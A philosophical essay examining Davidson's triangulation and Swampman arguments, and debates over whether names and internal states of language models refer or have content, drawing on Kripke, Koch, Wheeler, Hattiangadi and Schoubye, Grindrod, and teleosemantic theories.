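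Here *s* names a sentence of the speaker's language and *p* is a sentence of the interpreter's own. For German, one result would be that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. But a result can be true without giving the right meaning. Because grass is green, it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two requirements rule out the second result. The theory has to build the meanings of all sentences from the same stock of words, so an error about "Schnee" will lead to errors about other sentences, and it has to fit what speakers say and when they say it. More than one theory may still meet both requirements. Davidson compared this to recording a temperature in Celsius or in Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the pattern is the same.

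An interrogator reading a screen can see many sentences and how they fit together, but not what prompts them. He interprets the messages by reading them as English, and so assumes what the test should establish.

### Triangulation

In radical interpretation, the interpreter looks for the causes of a speaker's sentences, but everything has many causes. When someone says "Cow", the causes include the cow, the light it reflects, the activity in the speaker's nerves and, much further back, the big bang. In *Externalisms*, a paper for a 1996 conference, Davidson asked what picks out the cow from all of these, and what makes it a mistake to say "Cow" to a convincing fake. A creature that says it to cows and fakes alike may just have a disposition to respond to both. Adding more creatures that respond in the same way does not turn the disposition into a concept. All the sunflowers in a field turn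 towards the sun, but they have no concepts and so cannot misapply one.

His answer to both questions requires two creatures that perceive the same object and each other's responses to it. Suppose one says "Cow" when it sees cows and the other says "Vache". Each comes to associate the other's sound with cows. Different light reaches their eyes and their nerve signals are separate, so the cause common to both responses is the cow itself, where their lines of sight meet. Davidson called this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of fixing a position by taking sightings from two places. It also allows for error. If one creature says "Cow" to a fake and the other stays silent, each can notice that two responses that usually occur together did not.

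Davidson held that this triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient. Two lionesses form such a triangle when they corner a gazelle while watching each other's movements. An African bird that guides people to beehives corrects their course when they stray, but he saw no reason to suppose that it has the idea of a false belief. He made a similar point about machines that distinguish shapes and colours, which he said react appropriately without judging. He said the two creatures must also communicate in language for the triangle to support thought. He called this answer unhelpful because whatever explains language would already explain thought, and he did not expect anyone to analyse either in simpler terms.

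This is a problem for anyone who wants to use triangulation to decide whether a machine thinks, because they would already have to know whether its words are language. But Davidson suggested that a speaker who understands the difference between agreeing with others and being right will sometimes change her mind because the change fits further observations, not because others disagree. An observer can look for this in a machine. If it withdraws "The kettle is hot" whenever the user objects, it is just deferring to the user. It comes closer to what Davidson had in mind if it asks somebody to touch the kettle and keeps to its answer when the metal burns them.

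Triangulation also explains why Davidson thought the past mattered. When a teacher shows a child tables and says "table", the sound gets its meaning for the child from those first examples, even if the teacher thinks of herself as passing on a meaning the word already has. If the teacher has pointed only at fake cows, the child's word "cow" applies to fake cows, whatever other people mean by it. Davidson therefore thought we could be wrong about many things, but not generally wrong about the kinds of thing from which we learned our first words. He allowed that a single example may be enough, provided somebody points out the right object while it is there.

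### What knowing the program does not reveal

In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson argued that a developer who knows exactly how her machine works still cannot skip all this watching, because that knowledge would not by itself tell her what the machine thinks. A program specifies which symbols follow which, but not what they stand for. If the developer intends a symbol to represent a kettle, it represents a kettle to her, but not necessarily to the machine. Someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could likewise know every physical detail of the copy and have no idea what it was thinking.

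He illustrated the gap with a man counting sheep to get to sleep who has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". The man can still identify every animal by its number, and he can list the goats as numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11. But he can't use the list to say anything general about goats, such as that they have horns. In the same way, a physical description might pick out each of a person's thoughts without supplying the concepts that group them.

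Those concepts depend partly on standards of rationality. If someone believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, an interpreter has good reason not to read her next remark as saying that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, because a belief's logical relations to other beliefs partly determine which belief it is. Davidson thought that interpreters have to find a thinker largely reasonable by the interpreters' own standards, whereas physicists can identify quarks without judging whether they are reasonable. Lewis and Chalmers, who give the interpreter physical facts as well as behaviour, can accept this and still regard those facts as useful evidence.

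The relations between beliefs also mean that no machine can have just one belief. We can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but Davidson denied that the computer knows this, since it does not know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He said that until a system contains much of the basic information people have, we can say that information is represented in it, but not that the system has that information. He had in mind the computers of 1990, which played chess or stored timetables. A current language model can discuss flights, Turin and the days of the week, so it comes much closer to meeting this condition. The demand for a history is then the main obstacle left in his argument.

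### Swampman

Davidson's most famous case against thought without a history appeared in his 1987 paper *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and moves into Davidson's house. It appears to greet his friends in English and to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody notices any difference.

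Davidson concluded that Swampman recognises nobody, since he has never met anyone before. Davidson also held that Swampman cannot mean *house* by "house", because he did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning. He could not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

Davidson held that he and Swampman, like Putnam's doubles, are physically alike but differ in what they think. He compared this to how physically alike people can differ in whether they are grandfathers or are sunburned. When he returned to the example in *Representation and Interpretation*, he added that Swampman lacks thoughts because he has learned nothing from dealings with the world, not because of his strange birth. An artificial being that had learned in this way could have thoughts.

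Philosophers have given Swampman far more attention than Davidson did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Swampman appears only very briefly in Davidson's work and that Davidson later regretted using the example. But the conclusion about Swampman follows from the fourth premise of the argument against Turing, so dropping the example would not remove the difficulty.

### Two identical model files

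Davidson's Swampman problem can also be stated for language models. Suppose a laboratory trains a model and saves its weights to a file. Elsewhere, a faulty device fills a disk with random digits that happen to match the file exactly. Engineers load both files onto identical computers. Given the same prompts and the same random choices of token, the two systems produce the same replies, and their activations match at every step. An observer could not tell which one came from training by examining the systems as they are now.

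If thoughts require a history, and training is the right kind of history, then the trained system may have thoughts that the chance system lacks. An internalist, unlike an externalist, will find this absurd. The example does not settle which of them is right, but it does show that if history helps to constitute a thought, a complete record of a system's present state can leave out something needed to attribute that thought.

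Davidson thought we can justifiably attribute thoughts to a stranger without investigating her past, because we can infer the usual history from seeing that she is a person. When she says that the kettle is hot, for example, we take her to mean it without asking who taught her the word.

A stranger's competence is evidence that they have a past. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists some of the coincidences that Swampman requires: his eyes suit the way light travels through the local air, his lungs need its particular mixture of gases, and his speech matches that of the people around him. The paper suggests that the improbability of these coincidences partly explains some people's intuitions about him.

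For the model file, the improbability can be calculated. The Llama model in Jones and Bergen's experiment has 405 billion weights. If each takes up 16 bits, the file contains about 6.5 trillion bits, and the chance that random digits would match all of them is:

1 in 2^(6.5 trillion), or roughly 1 in 10^(2 trillion)

Many slightly different files would work just as well, which raises the odds of one arising by chance, but not nearly enough to matter. Anyone who finds a working model can be practically certain that somebody trained it or copied it from a trained one.

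The observer can therefore ignore the chance file for the same reason that she can ignore Block's table. But knowing that a machine has some history does not tell her which one. Engineers could easily build Davidson's dog-detecting computer, so it is not wildly improbable like the chance file, and its correct answers would be what we would expect from a machine that had learned about dogs by encountering them. People usually learn to say "dog" by encountering dogs, but machines commonly come to use the word in several different ways, so a machine's correct use of it is much weaker evidence for any particular history.

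Operators often run many copies of a commercial model at once, which raises a question that Swampman does not: whether a copy shares the original's history. A copy has its weights because the original was trained, whereas Davidson's life did not cause Swampman's brain to be the way it is. If the history belongs to the weights, every copy shares it, but if each running system needs its own history, a chatbot has hardly any when the user types her first message. Davidson held that a thinker "must have learned a great deal", but he had no need to say whose learning counts, because people cannot copy what they have learned into a second body.

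### Does a missing history remove thought altogether?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some thoughts require causal contact with their objects. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that behaves exactly like a man called John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he isn't referring to Plato, because nothing connects him to Plato. Kuczynski also agrees with Davidson that behaving like a thinker is not enough to make something a thinker. But he argues that Davidson's reasoning shows only that Robo-John lacks certain concepts, not that he cannot think.

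Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat, which receives the same stimulation as a normal brain but from a different source. It cannot have thoughts about Socrates or water, but Kuczynski thinks it could dream, do mathematics as well as anyone and understand what a leg is, since a leg is whatever plays a certain role in a creature's movement. It could also grasp the proposition that some four-legged creature is moving about, which is not about any particular animal. If the brain could grasp no propositions at all without causal contact, Kuczynski says, we should stop defining intelligence as skill with propositions, because Einstein's duplicate in a vat would obviously not be stupid.

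Some of these examples challenge Davidson more than others. A person who dreams of a unicorn has usually seen horses and horns, so her dream shows that she can think without a present object, but not that she can think without past interaction with objects. The concept of a leg relies on other concepts, such as body, ground and support, and Davidson could ask what connects the brain's versions of those concepts to actual bodies and ground. Mathematics is harder for him to account for, since nobody learns about prime numbers by physically interacting with them.

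Davidson's best reply would draw on triangulation. He held that having any concept requires understanding error, which in turn requires interaction with somebody else. If so, a system that had never interacted with anyone would lack mathematical concepts as well. But *Externalisms* presents this as a thesis and does not rule out every other way of coming to understand error. A solitary system that checks a proof, finds a faulty step and repairs it seems to have some grasp of the difference between looking right and being right. Kuczynski is therefore correct that a lack of contact with dogs, Plato and water does not by itself rule out thought. Davidson's own wording shows this gap in his argument, since he wrote that the computer "can't mean" *dog* and then, more cautiously, that there is "no reason to think" it means anything at all.

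Another objection comes from within Davidson's own theory. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* (2019) reports an argument by the philosophers Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig that radical interpretation needs only a speaker's present responses to present surroundings. The interpreter never asks how the speaker learned his words. She would find Swampman perfectly intelligible and attribute to him the beliefs she would have attributed to Davidson. Lepore and Ludwig recommend giving up the historical requirement. They think that adding it to the theory would need a separate justification and would undermine the claim that the interpreter's standpoint is basic.

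A defender of Davidson can answer that triangulation and ostensive learning supply the missing justification. That answer helps explain why a learner's first examples matter, but it does not remove the conflict. Davidson said that human interpretation is the only test for thought, yet Swampman would satisfy any interpreter who did not know about the lightning. The conflict would also fade over time. As Swampman met real houses and people, he would acquire the history he lacked and, by Davidson's standards, gradually begin to have thoughts, even though nothing in his behaviour would show the change.

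Jerry Fodor's theory of content avoids this result by basing a thought's content on what would cause the thought in nearby possible circumstances, regardless of what caused it in the past. Houses would cause Swampman's "house" thoughts, so he has thoughts about houses from the start. But the theory also seems to imply that Davidson and his double on Twin Earth mean the same thing by "water", and Putnam used the Twin Earth example to argue that they don't.

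### Whether Swampman deserves an answer

Dennett thought the example was not worth discussing. In a short 1996 piece, *Cow-sharks, Magnets, and Swampman*, he imagined a cow giving birth to something that matched a shark atom for atom, and suggested that a biologist asked whether it was a shark would assume the question was a joke. Our concepts developed for a world in which such things do not happen, so he saw nothing to learn from trying to apply them to these cases. His interpretationism also gives him little reason to care about Swampman's lack of a past, since attributing beliefs to Swampman would predict his behaviour as well as it predicted Davidson's. The philosopher William Lycan wanted to stop discussing the example for a different reason. According to *Swampman*, a post on a philosophy blog, he pointed out that people disagree about whether Swampman has thoughts, and each side finds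 its answer obvious.

A philosopher who claims that thought requires a history cannot dismiss the Swampman case so easily, because competent speech and a history of learning always go together in real life. Only an imaginary case can separate them to show which one a theory requires. Dennett's complaint is more persuasive about what the case proves, since if people's reactions to Swampman conflict, those reactions cannot support a theory on their own.

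*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* objects instead that the story is incoherent. Swampman appears in a different part of the swamp, with a brain that registers Davidson's position and posture, so everything he sees and feels would conflict with what he expects. According to the paper, he might be radically confused, perhaps permanently, and would not calmly walk home to write philosophy. But a person thrown several metres by an explosion is also confused when she regains consciousness, and she usually recovers. In any case, the objection does not apply to the two model files. A stored file has no posture and no expectations about its location, and operators routinely start the same file on computers in different places.

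### A text-only model, an agent with tools and a robot

A text-only chatbot fails Davidson's amended test almost by definition, because it receives only text and the interrogator cannot watch it respond to a kettle. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, a Turkish-language article on Davidson and machine intelligence, accordingly concludes that sophisticated language models do not overcome his objection, and calls for tests that take interaction and context into account. In his essays on Turing, Davidson does not answer the separate question of whether a model can acquire a connection with kettles indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text.

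A text-only model does encounter some things directly, though. If a user pastes a sonnet into the conversation, the sonnet causes both the user's remarks and the model's, and each responds to what the other says about it. They can disagree about how many lines it has and then count them. Davidson's examples of shared objects are things that both parties perceive, and it is unclear whether he would have counted processing tokens as perceiving. If so, the model has a better claim to thoughts about commas and rhymes than to thoughts about kettles. Kuczynski would add thoughts about numbers.

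An agent that acts through tools has more of this kind of contact. When a programmer asks it to repair a program, it opens a file, changes a line, runs the program and reads the error message, and the programmer can look at the same file and message. If she says that the fault is on line 40, the agent can run a test and report that it is on line 52. Both are responding to the same object and to each other, and when they disagree, the program's behaviour can show who was right. An agent that went through many such episodes during reinforcement learning also has a history of interacting with files and programs, which helped shape its weights. By Davidson's standards, there is a much better case that it means something by "file" than by "kettle".

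The same agent could read a kettle's temperature from an internet-connected thermometer. Its reply "The kettle is still hot" would then depend on both the kettle and the number the thermometer sends, and an observer might wonder which of the two the reply is about. Triangulation suggests a test in which the thermometer sticks at 92 degrees while the kettle cools, and the user reports that the metal feels cold. If the agent goes on calling the kettle hot, it may be doing no more than converting numbers into sentences. If it suggests that the thermometer is broken and asks her to check again, its reply seems to track the kettle, with the number as evidence. One such reply would not be enough, since the training text contains many stories about faulty instruments, but a consistent pattern across unfamiliar devices would be harder to attribute to those stories.

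A robot with a camera can take the whole of Davidson's amended test. The interrogator can walk around the kitchen with it, move the kettle, point at things and see what it says. But a perfect performance on its first day would not satisfy Davidson, because the robot might be a more elaborate version of the dog-detecting computer. He would want to know how it came to respond to kettles as it does. A robot that learned the word "kettle" while people handed it kettles and corrected it would have much the same kind of history as a child.

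Many robots would fall between these cases. Suppose engineers trained the robot's vision system on photographs that people had labelled "kettle". The robot has never encountered a kettle, but real kettles caused the photographs, and the people who labelled them knew what they were looking at. Davidson's two essays give different answers about whether this robot can have thoughts about kettles. *Turing's Test* denies that a computer can mean *dog* if it has never experienced one, which seems to exclude the robot. *Representation and Interpretation* first requires only that a thought "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples", and the photographs seem to meet that condition. It then requires a history of causal interactions with objects of the same sort, and an engineer could read this as either including or excluding contact through photographs. If photographs don't count, the robot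 begins to acquire thoughts about kettles when it starts work in the kitchen, but if they do, it may already have them by then.

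## Whether names in a model's output refer through its training text

People today can talk about Plato only because others have passed on his name. A language model also gets the name from people, through their writing. Davidson's essays on Turing do not settle whether such an indirect connection can give a word its meaning, but several philosophers have since taken up the question.

Whether names in a model's output refer to anything matters because observers usually attribute thoughts to a model by reading its sentences. Someone who reads "Plato was born in Athens" takes the sentence to be about Plato and concludes that the model believes something about him. If the model's word "Plato" refers to no one, the sentence is not about anybody and cannot express a thought about Plato.

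The differences between theories of reference are easier to see with an obscure person than with Plato, who appears in so much text. Suppose that five documents in a model's training text, including a parish history and a museum catalogue, mention Hester Quayle, an imaginary nineteenth-century mapmaker. A user asks where Hester Quayle was born, and the model replies, "Hester Quayle was born in Peel."

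### Putnam's test for reference

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined using Turing's game to test for reference instead of thought. The interrogator converses with an unseen partner and has to decide whether its words refer to things, as his own do. Putnam argued that a machine could pass without referring to anything. His machine has no senses, only rules for answering sentences with sentences. It talks fluently about apples but could not recognise one, and it would keep talking the same way if every apple vanished.

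Putnam compared the machine's talk to a picture that an ant happens to trace in the sand. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the example. Some ants leave tracks that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, whereas the ants have said nothing. Since the two strings look the same, the difference must lie in where they came from, which a conversation does not reveal.

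Putnam knew that the people who designed his machine would have seen apples, but he thought this connection too weak because the machine can't detect whether apples still exist. His reason is less convincing for names of the dead. A schoolchild who has just heard of Hester Quayle can't detect anything about her either, but he can ask where she was born, and a theory of reference has to explain how.

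### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people can use a name to refer to someone despite ignorance and error, contrary to an older view that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with it. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. The description Luke associates with "Peano" fits Gödel, but when Luke uses the name, he still refers to Peano. Koch (2025) gives a similar example in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. Martha, who has been out of touch for years, first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who claims that he was not born in the United States. When she asks other people whether this is true, she is asking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

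Kripke's alternative starts with parents naming a baby. They use the name with friends, who use it with others, so it spreads along a chain of speakers. Someone far along the chain refers to the person who was named, even if he cannot describe that person or remember where he heard the name. Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark starts a new chain.

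The chain for Hester Quayle's name runs from her parents through her neighbours and customers to the people who wrote the five documents. Anyone who reads one of these documents can then talk about her, even if the birthplace it gives is wrong. Luke needed only one sentence, so five documents are more than enough for a human reader. The dispute is over whether a model trained on them also joins the chain.

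### The case for inherited reference

Koch argues that a model does join the chain. He assumes that current models have no mental states, which makes his task harder because Kripke's condition mentions an intention. His argument has five steps:

1. The people who wrote the training text belong to chains of speakers that lead back to the people they name.
2. Whoever borrows a name must do something to ensure that she will use it as others have. Human speakers usually do this by intending to.
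3. After that, no further intention is necessary. People use names more or less automatically, and their uses go on referring to the same person unless they decide to use the name differently.
4. Training does for a model what the intention does for a human speaker, because it makes the model use words as the authors of the text used them.
5. A model without intentions cannot decide to use a name differently, so the names in its output refer to whatever they refer to in the training text.

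On this account, "Hester Quayle" in the model's reply refers to the mapmaker. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for her, it has produced a false sentence about her.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and Koch infers that reference is preserved along with the pattern of words. He thinks the design rules out cases like the aardvark, but a conversation can easily produce one. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what to feed him, a reply that recommends termites for Napoleon is not about the emperor. Koch allows that a chatbot might take over a name from a user's message, with a reference limited to that chat. We therefore cannot tell from the training text alone which chain a name in a reply belongs to.

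In the example, the user typed Quayle's name before the model did. If a chat message can pass on a name, the reply would refer to Quayle even if the developers had left out all five documents and the model had made up a birthplace. An observer could therefore conclude that the name refers to her without knowing whether the answer came from anything written about her.

Mandelkern and Linzen reach a more cautious conclusion. A common objection is that a model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a string cannot determine what it refers to. They accept the point about form but reply that the strings in the training text also have histories, which connect them to people and things whether or not the model has access to those histories. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either, and he is mistaken about whom it leads to. The same goes for common nouns. In Putnam's example,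 a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if he points to an elm and calls it a beech.

They think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of a name goes back to the name's bearer. They think a model's ordinary-seeming use of language is evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have a decisive argument. They also consider whether a speaker must intend to use words as her community does. If so, the intention must be very slight, since young children refer to things without ever thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

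Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned language entirely through a screen. When he writes about Peano, it seems natural to say that he refers to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks isolation from the world rules out reference. But Izzy is human, so readers will assume he means something by his messages and wants to use words as his correspondents do. The example does not help with a system for which that assumption is in doubt.

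### Whether training connects a model to the chain

The philosopher Samuel Wheeler objects to the fourth step of Koch's argument. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he argues that training uses internet posts only as data on which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about anything. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the result does not depend on what the authors meant. In his view, models are therefore not part of the chains that connect human speakers to the people they name.

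Wheeler nevertheless thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to produce true and relevant answers. His thermostat displays the sentence "The temperature is 70.3 F", which is true even though the thermostat intends nothing. He also describes an email account that he shares with his son, whose name is Samuel too. Their bank sends each of them automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but each message refers to one of them because of what he wrote on a form and how the bank set up its system.

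The email example fits the case of Hester Quayle imperfectly. The model's designers have probably never heard of her, so their general intention that it should give true answers does not pick her out. In the bank's case, the customer who filled in the form supplies the connection to a particular man. For Quayle, the people who wrote the five documents come closest to filling that role. Wheeler accepts that a model's sentences mean something only because people wrote its training text intentionally, and that a chance duplicate of the model would say nothing true. He and Koch therefore agree that the reply is about Quayle and that this depends on the documents.

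Wheeler's and Koch's accounts could still differ if the documents were mostly wrong. Wheeler suggests that a model treats names much as the older theory did, as standing for whoever fits a collection of descriptions. Suppose all five documents credit Quayle with surveys her cousin carried out. If descriptions determine reference, the model's "Hester Quayle" may stand for the cousin, but on Koch's account it stands for Quayle, as Luke's "Peano" stands for Peano.

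The comparison with counting "and" also leaves out the fact that a trained model produces new sentences containing "Quayle" because people wrote about her, while a word count produces no new sentences. Wheeler supports his account of training partly by asking ChatGPT how it works. This is weak evidence because, by ChatGPT's own account, such answers repeat published descriptions and do not come from introspection. Some of its other answers also support Koch's position, including one that describes the model's representation of "Botticelli" as inheriting its shape from how a community has used the name.

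### Whether a name needs an intention behind it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot have those intentions. On their view, names in a model's output do not refer, through its training text or in any other way, and "Hester Quayle was born in Peel" is neither true nor false when a model produces it.

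Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument for requiring intentions with ambiguity. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees the cricket bat and assumes she means that. They expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the argument to language in general, because any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages. A speaker who says that something is in the boot might mean footwear or part of a car, depending on which variety of English she intends to speak.

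The intentions can be implicit. Sita does not have to think about meaning, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". The paper gives several reasons for denying that models have anything similar. Developers split text into tokens by frequency, not meaning, so "Quayle" might become "Qu" and "ayle". The same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its processing indicates that its data are words. Because training rewards only prediction, any implicit intention in the network would be an intention to predict tokens.

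These reasons vary in strength. Letters have no meaning by themselves either, but people can read words made of them. Inferring what a network represents from its first training objective is risky, as Millière and Buckner warned, and developers now also train models to complete tasks. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) describes studies in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of the language model BERT. The classifiers could recover grammatical roles and which expressions in a text referred to the same thing, although nobody had labelled these in BERT's training text. This is evidence against the claim that splitting text into tokens destroys everything relevant to meaning, though it does not show that BERT intends to communicate.

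Namesakes cause a more specific difficulty. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), propose a theory of reference for AI that does not require intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the book's principle that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. They object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has only one vector for the name. On that principle, if most of the training text about a Muhammad concerns the boxer, the name refers to the boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. Similarly, if thousands of pages discussed a film star called Hester Quayle, the mapmaker's five documents would count for very little.

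This objection does not account for how current models process a name. As Grindrod explains, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts with one vector for each word and repeatedly adjusts it according to the surrounding words. The vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers therefore ends up different from the one in a sentence about loans. If the user mentions maps, the model's vector for "Quayle" will differ from the one it would have computed in a discussion of films, and the information it draws on may come from a different source too. The difficulty remains if the user gives no clue. If a person answered "Peel", we could ask her which Quayle she meant. With the model, we may be able to say only that its answer came from documents about the mapmaker, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that this gives the name a reference.

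Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one case in which the speaker's own understanding does not determine the meaning. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in a window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it is, the original speaker's intention settles what she has reported. Koch describes models in a similar way, but Sita intends to pass on what she heard. Koch thinks this intention matters only because it keeps her use of the word in line with earlier uses, so anything else with the same effect would do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the intention is part of what makes her sounds English words. The case for a model's names referring depends largely on which view of the intention is right.

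Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why outputs seem meaningful. Readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them, which gives them what the paper calls "ersatz meaning". Our user can read the reply this way and learn that Quayle was born in Peel. If the reply is wrong, though, she cannot strictly call it a false statement about Quayle, and all talk of models making false claims must be reinterpreted similarly. This is a considerable drawback, but the view is consistent.

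### Meaning that depends on an existing language

Grindrod argues that the debate has often relied on theories of how mental states come to be about something, when it needed theories of how utterances do. He doubts that predicting words gives a model mental states about the world. But an utterance can draw on an existing language, so it may need much less from whoever or whatever produces it. Intentions may have been essential to establish the convention that a certain name stands for Quayle, without being necessary each time somebody follows it.

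Grindrod develops this idea in two ways. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the named person directly and can add to the information that goes with the name, while consumers rely on that information. Quayle's neighbours were producers. Evans thought that everyone who uses the name of someone long dead is a consumer, so whoever wrote the museum catalogue is in much the same position as the model. Unlike a human speaker, the model is a consumer of every name it uses. But Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, and Grindrod has to drop this requirement.

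Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan's theory that a word's meaning depends on the history of its reproduction. People have kept repeating "Hester Quayle" because it lets them tell each other about her, and a new instance of the name is meaningful if this function helps explain why it was produced. The function does not explain the ants' tracks, but Grindrod thinks it explains a language model's outputs, because the model has picked up on why people use words where they do. He contrasts this with a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, which analyses language too shallowly for the function to explain its outputs.

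The contrast is least clear for rare names. From only five documents, a large model may have learned little more than that "Peel" follows "Hester Quayle was born in", so its processing of her name would not be much deeper than the simple program's. Grindrod's argument is therefore more convincing for Plato than for Quayle. Koch's argument does not have this weakness, since a chain of speakers can pass on a name to someone who knows almost nothing about its bearer.

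Grindrod also doesn't fully resolve the problem of ambiguity. He mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that later events can help determine what a word referred to. If the user replies, "Thanks, I'm writing about her maps", and the conversation continues on that subject, this might determine that the model's earlier answer was about the mapmaker. Grindrod says that explaining how words such as "that" refer will take much more work, because theories that don't appeal to intentions often rely on pointing or on what is visible, and a model may have access to neither.

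### Reference without understanding

Suppose a museum plays a recording of an actor saying "Hester Quayle was born in Peel" whenever a visitor presses a button. The name in the recording refers to Quayle, and the sentence is true if she was born there, but the loudspeaker has no belief about her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a similar point about photocopies, which keep the meaning of the original because the copier does not change the text. They deny that models preserve meaning this way, but a model that did could still understand as little as the copier.

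Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, is careful to discuss what a word refers to, which can differ from what a speaker refers to in using it. In an example of Kripke's, someone sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says that Jones is raking leaves. Her word "Jones" refers to Jones, but the man she has in mind is Smith. A model's word "Quayle" might likewise refer to Quayle without the model having anyone in mind. Koch's argument cannot be evidence that a model has thoughts, since he assumes that it has none.

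Unlike a recording, a chatbot can use Quayle's name in sentences nobody has written before and answer further questions about her. These abilities may be evidence of thought, but they would need to be assessed separately from the chain that connects the name to her.

If a model expresses a belief by saying "Hester Quayle was born in Peel", inherited reference would help explain why the belief is about Quayle and not her cousin. It would also answer a sceptic who says the model cannot express beliefs about her because its words stand for nothing. But it would not show that the model has the belief. If the user had asked for a historical novel about Quayle, the same sentence might appear in it. The name would still refer to her, but the sentence would give the user no reason to think the model believed it.

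## Whether training gives a model's internal states content

Even if the name "Hester Quayle" in a model's reply refers to the mapmaker, the reply expresses a belief about her only if some state inside the model is also about her. A word can get its reference from the people who used it earlier, but a pattern of activations is not part of any public language, so its content must come from somewhere else. According to teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, a state's content comes from its selection history, the process by which evolution, learning or training kept the state because of what it did.

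### Dretske and Millikan on how states acquire content

A state can carry information without having content. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nobody thinks they have content. A tree that fails to grow a ring in a dry year has not made a mistake.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that an internal indicator gains content when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and becomes ill. Some state in the jay's brain already occurred whenever it saw a monarch, but did not affect its behaviour. Now the state makes the jay turn away. Learning gave the state this effect because it indicates monarchs, so the state has the function of indicating them and therefore represents them. Dretske thought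 that this learning had to happen within the animal's own lifetime for the content to explain its behaviour in the way a belief does, which rules out reflexes fixed by evolution.

Ruth Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), argued that the content of a state or signal depends on what its users needed in order to succeed in the past. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so on this account the slap means danger. A signal does not have to be reliable to have content. Most slaps may be false alarms, since one timely dive can make up for many wasted ones.

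The two approaches can disagree about what a state represents. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things. If we emphasise what the frog's visual state indicates, it seems to represent a small dark moving thing. On Millikan's account, it represents food, because flicking the tongue fed earlier frogs only when the small dark thing was edible. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it on Millikan's account, but on the first reading the frog represented the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food.

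Both accounts fit a common schema:

S represents F if (1) S carries information about F, and (2) evolution, learning or training kept S because it did.

The second condition makes error possible. Learning gave the jay's state its role because of monarchs, so the state is mistaken when a harmless butterfly with the same markings makes the jay turn away. If a state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent "monarch or lookalike" and could never be wrong. The standard objection to making content depend on the past is Swampman, who has no past and so would have no contentful states.

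### The two conditions applied to language models

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each unknown word is defined only by other unknown words. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but if it learns only from text, it seems to have the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training can solve it. In their view, a model's internal states are about the world if they satisfy both conditions in the schema.

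The first condition concerns information. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces the causal chain from things and events through human practice and language to training data, and from there to a model's parameters, hidden states and outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the chain preserves some of the world's structure because, for example, people tend to mention events in the order they happened and to use words for similar colours in similar contexts. They accept that the connection is indirect, but point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it because others have told them about it.

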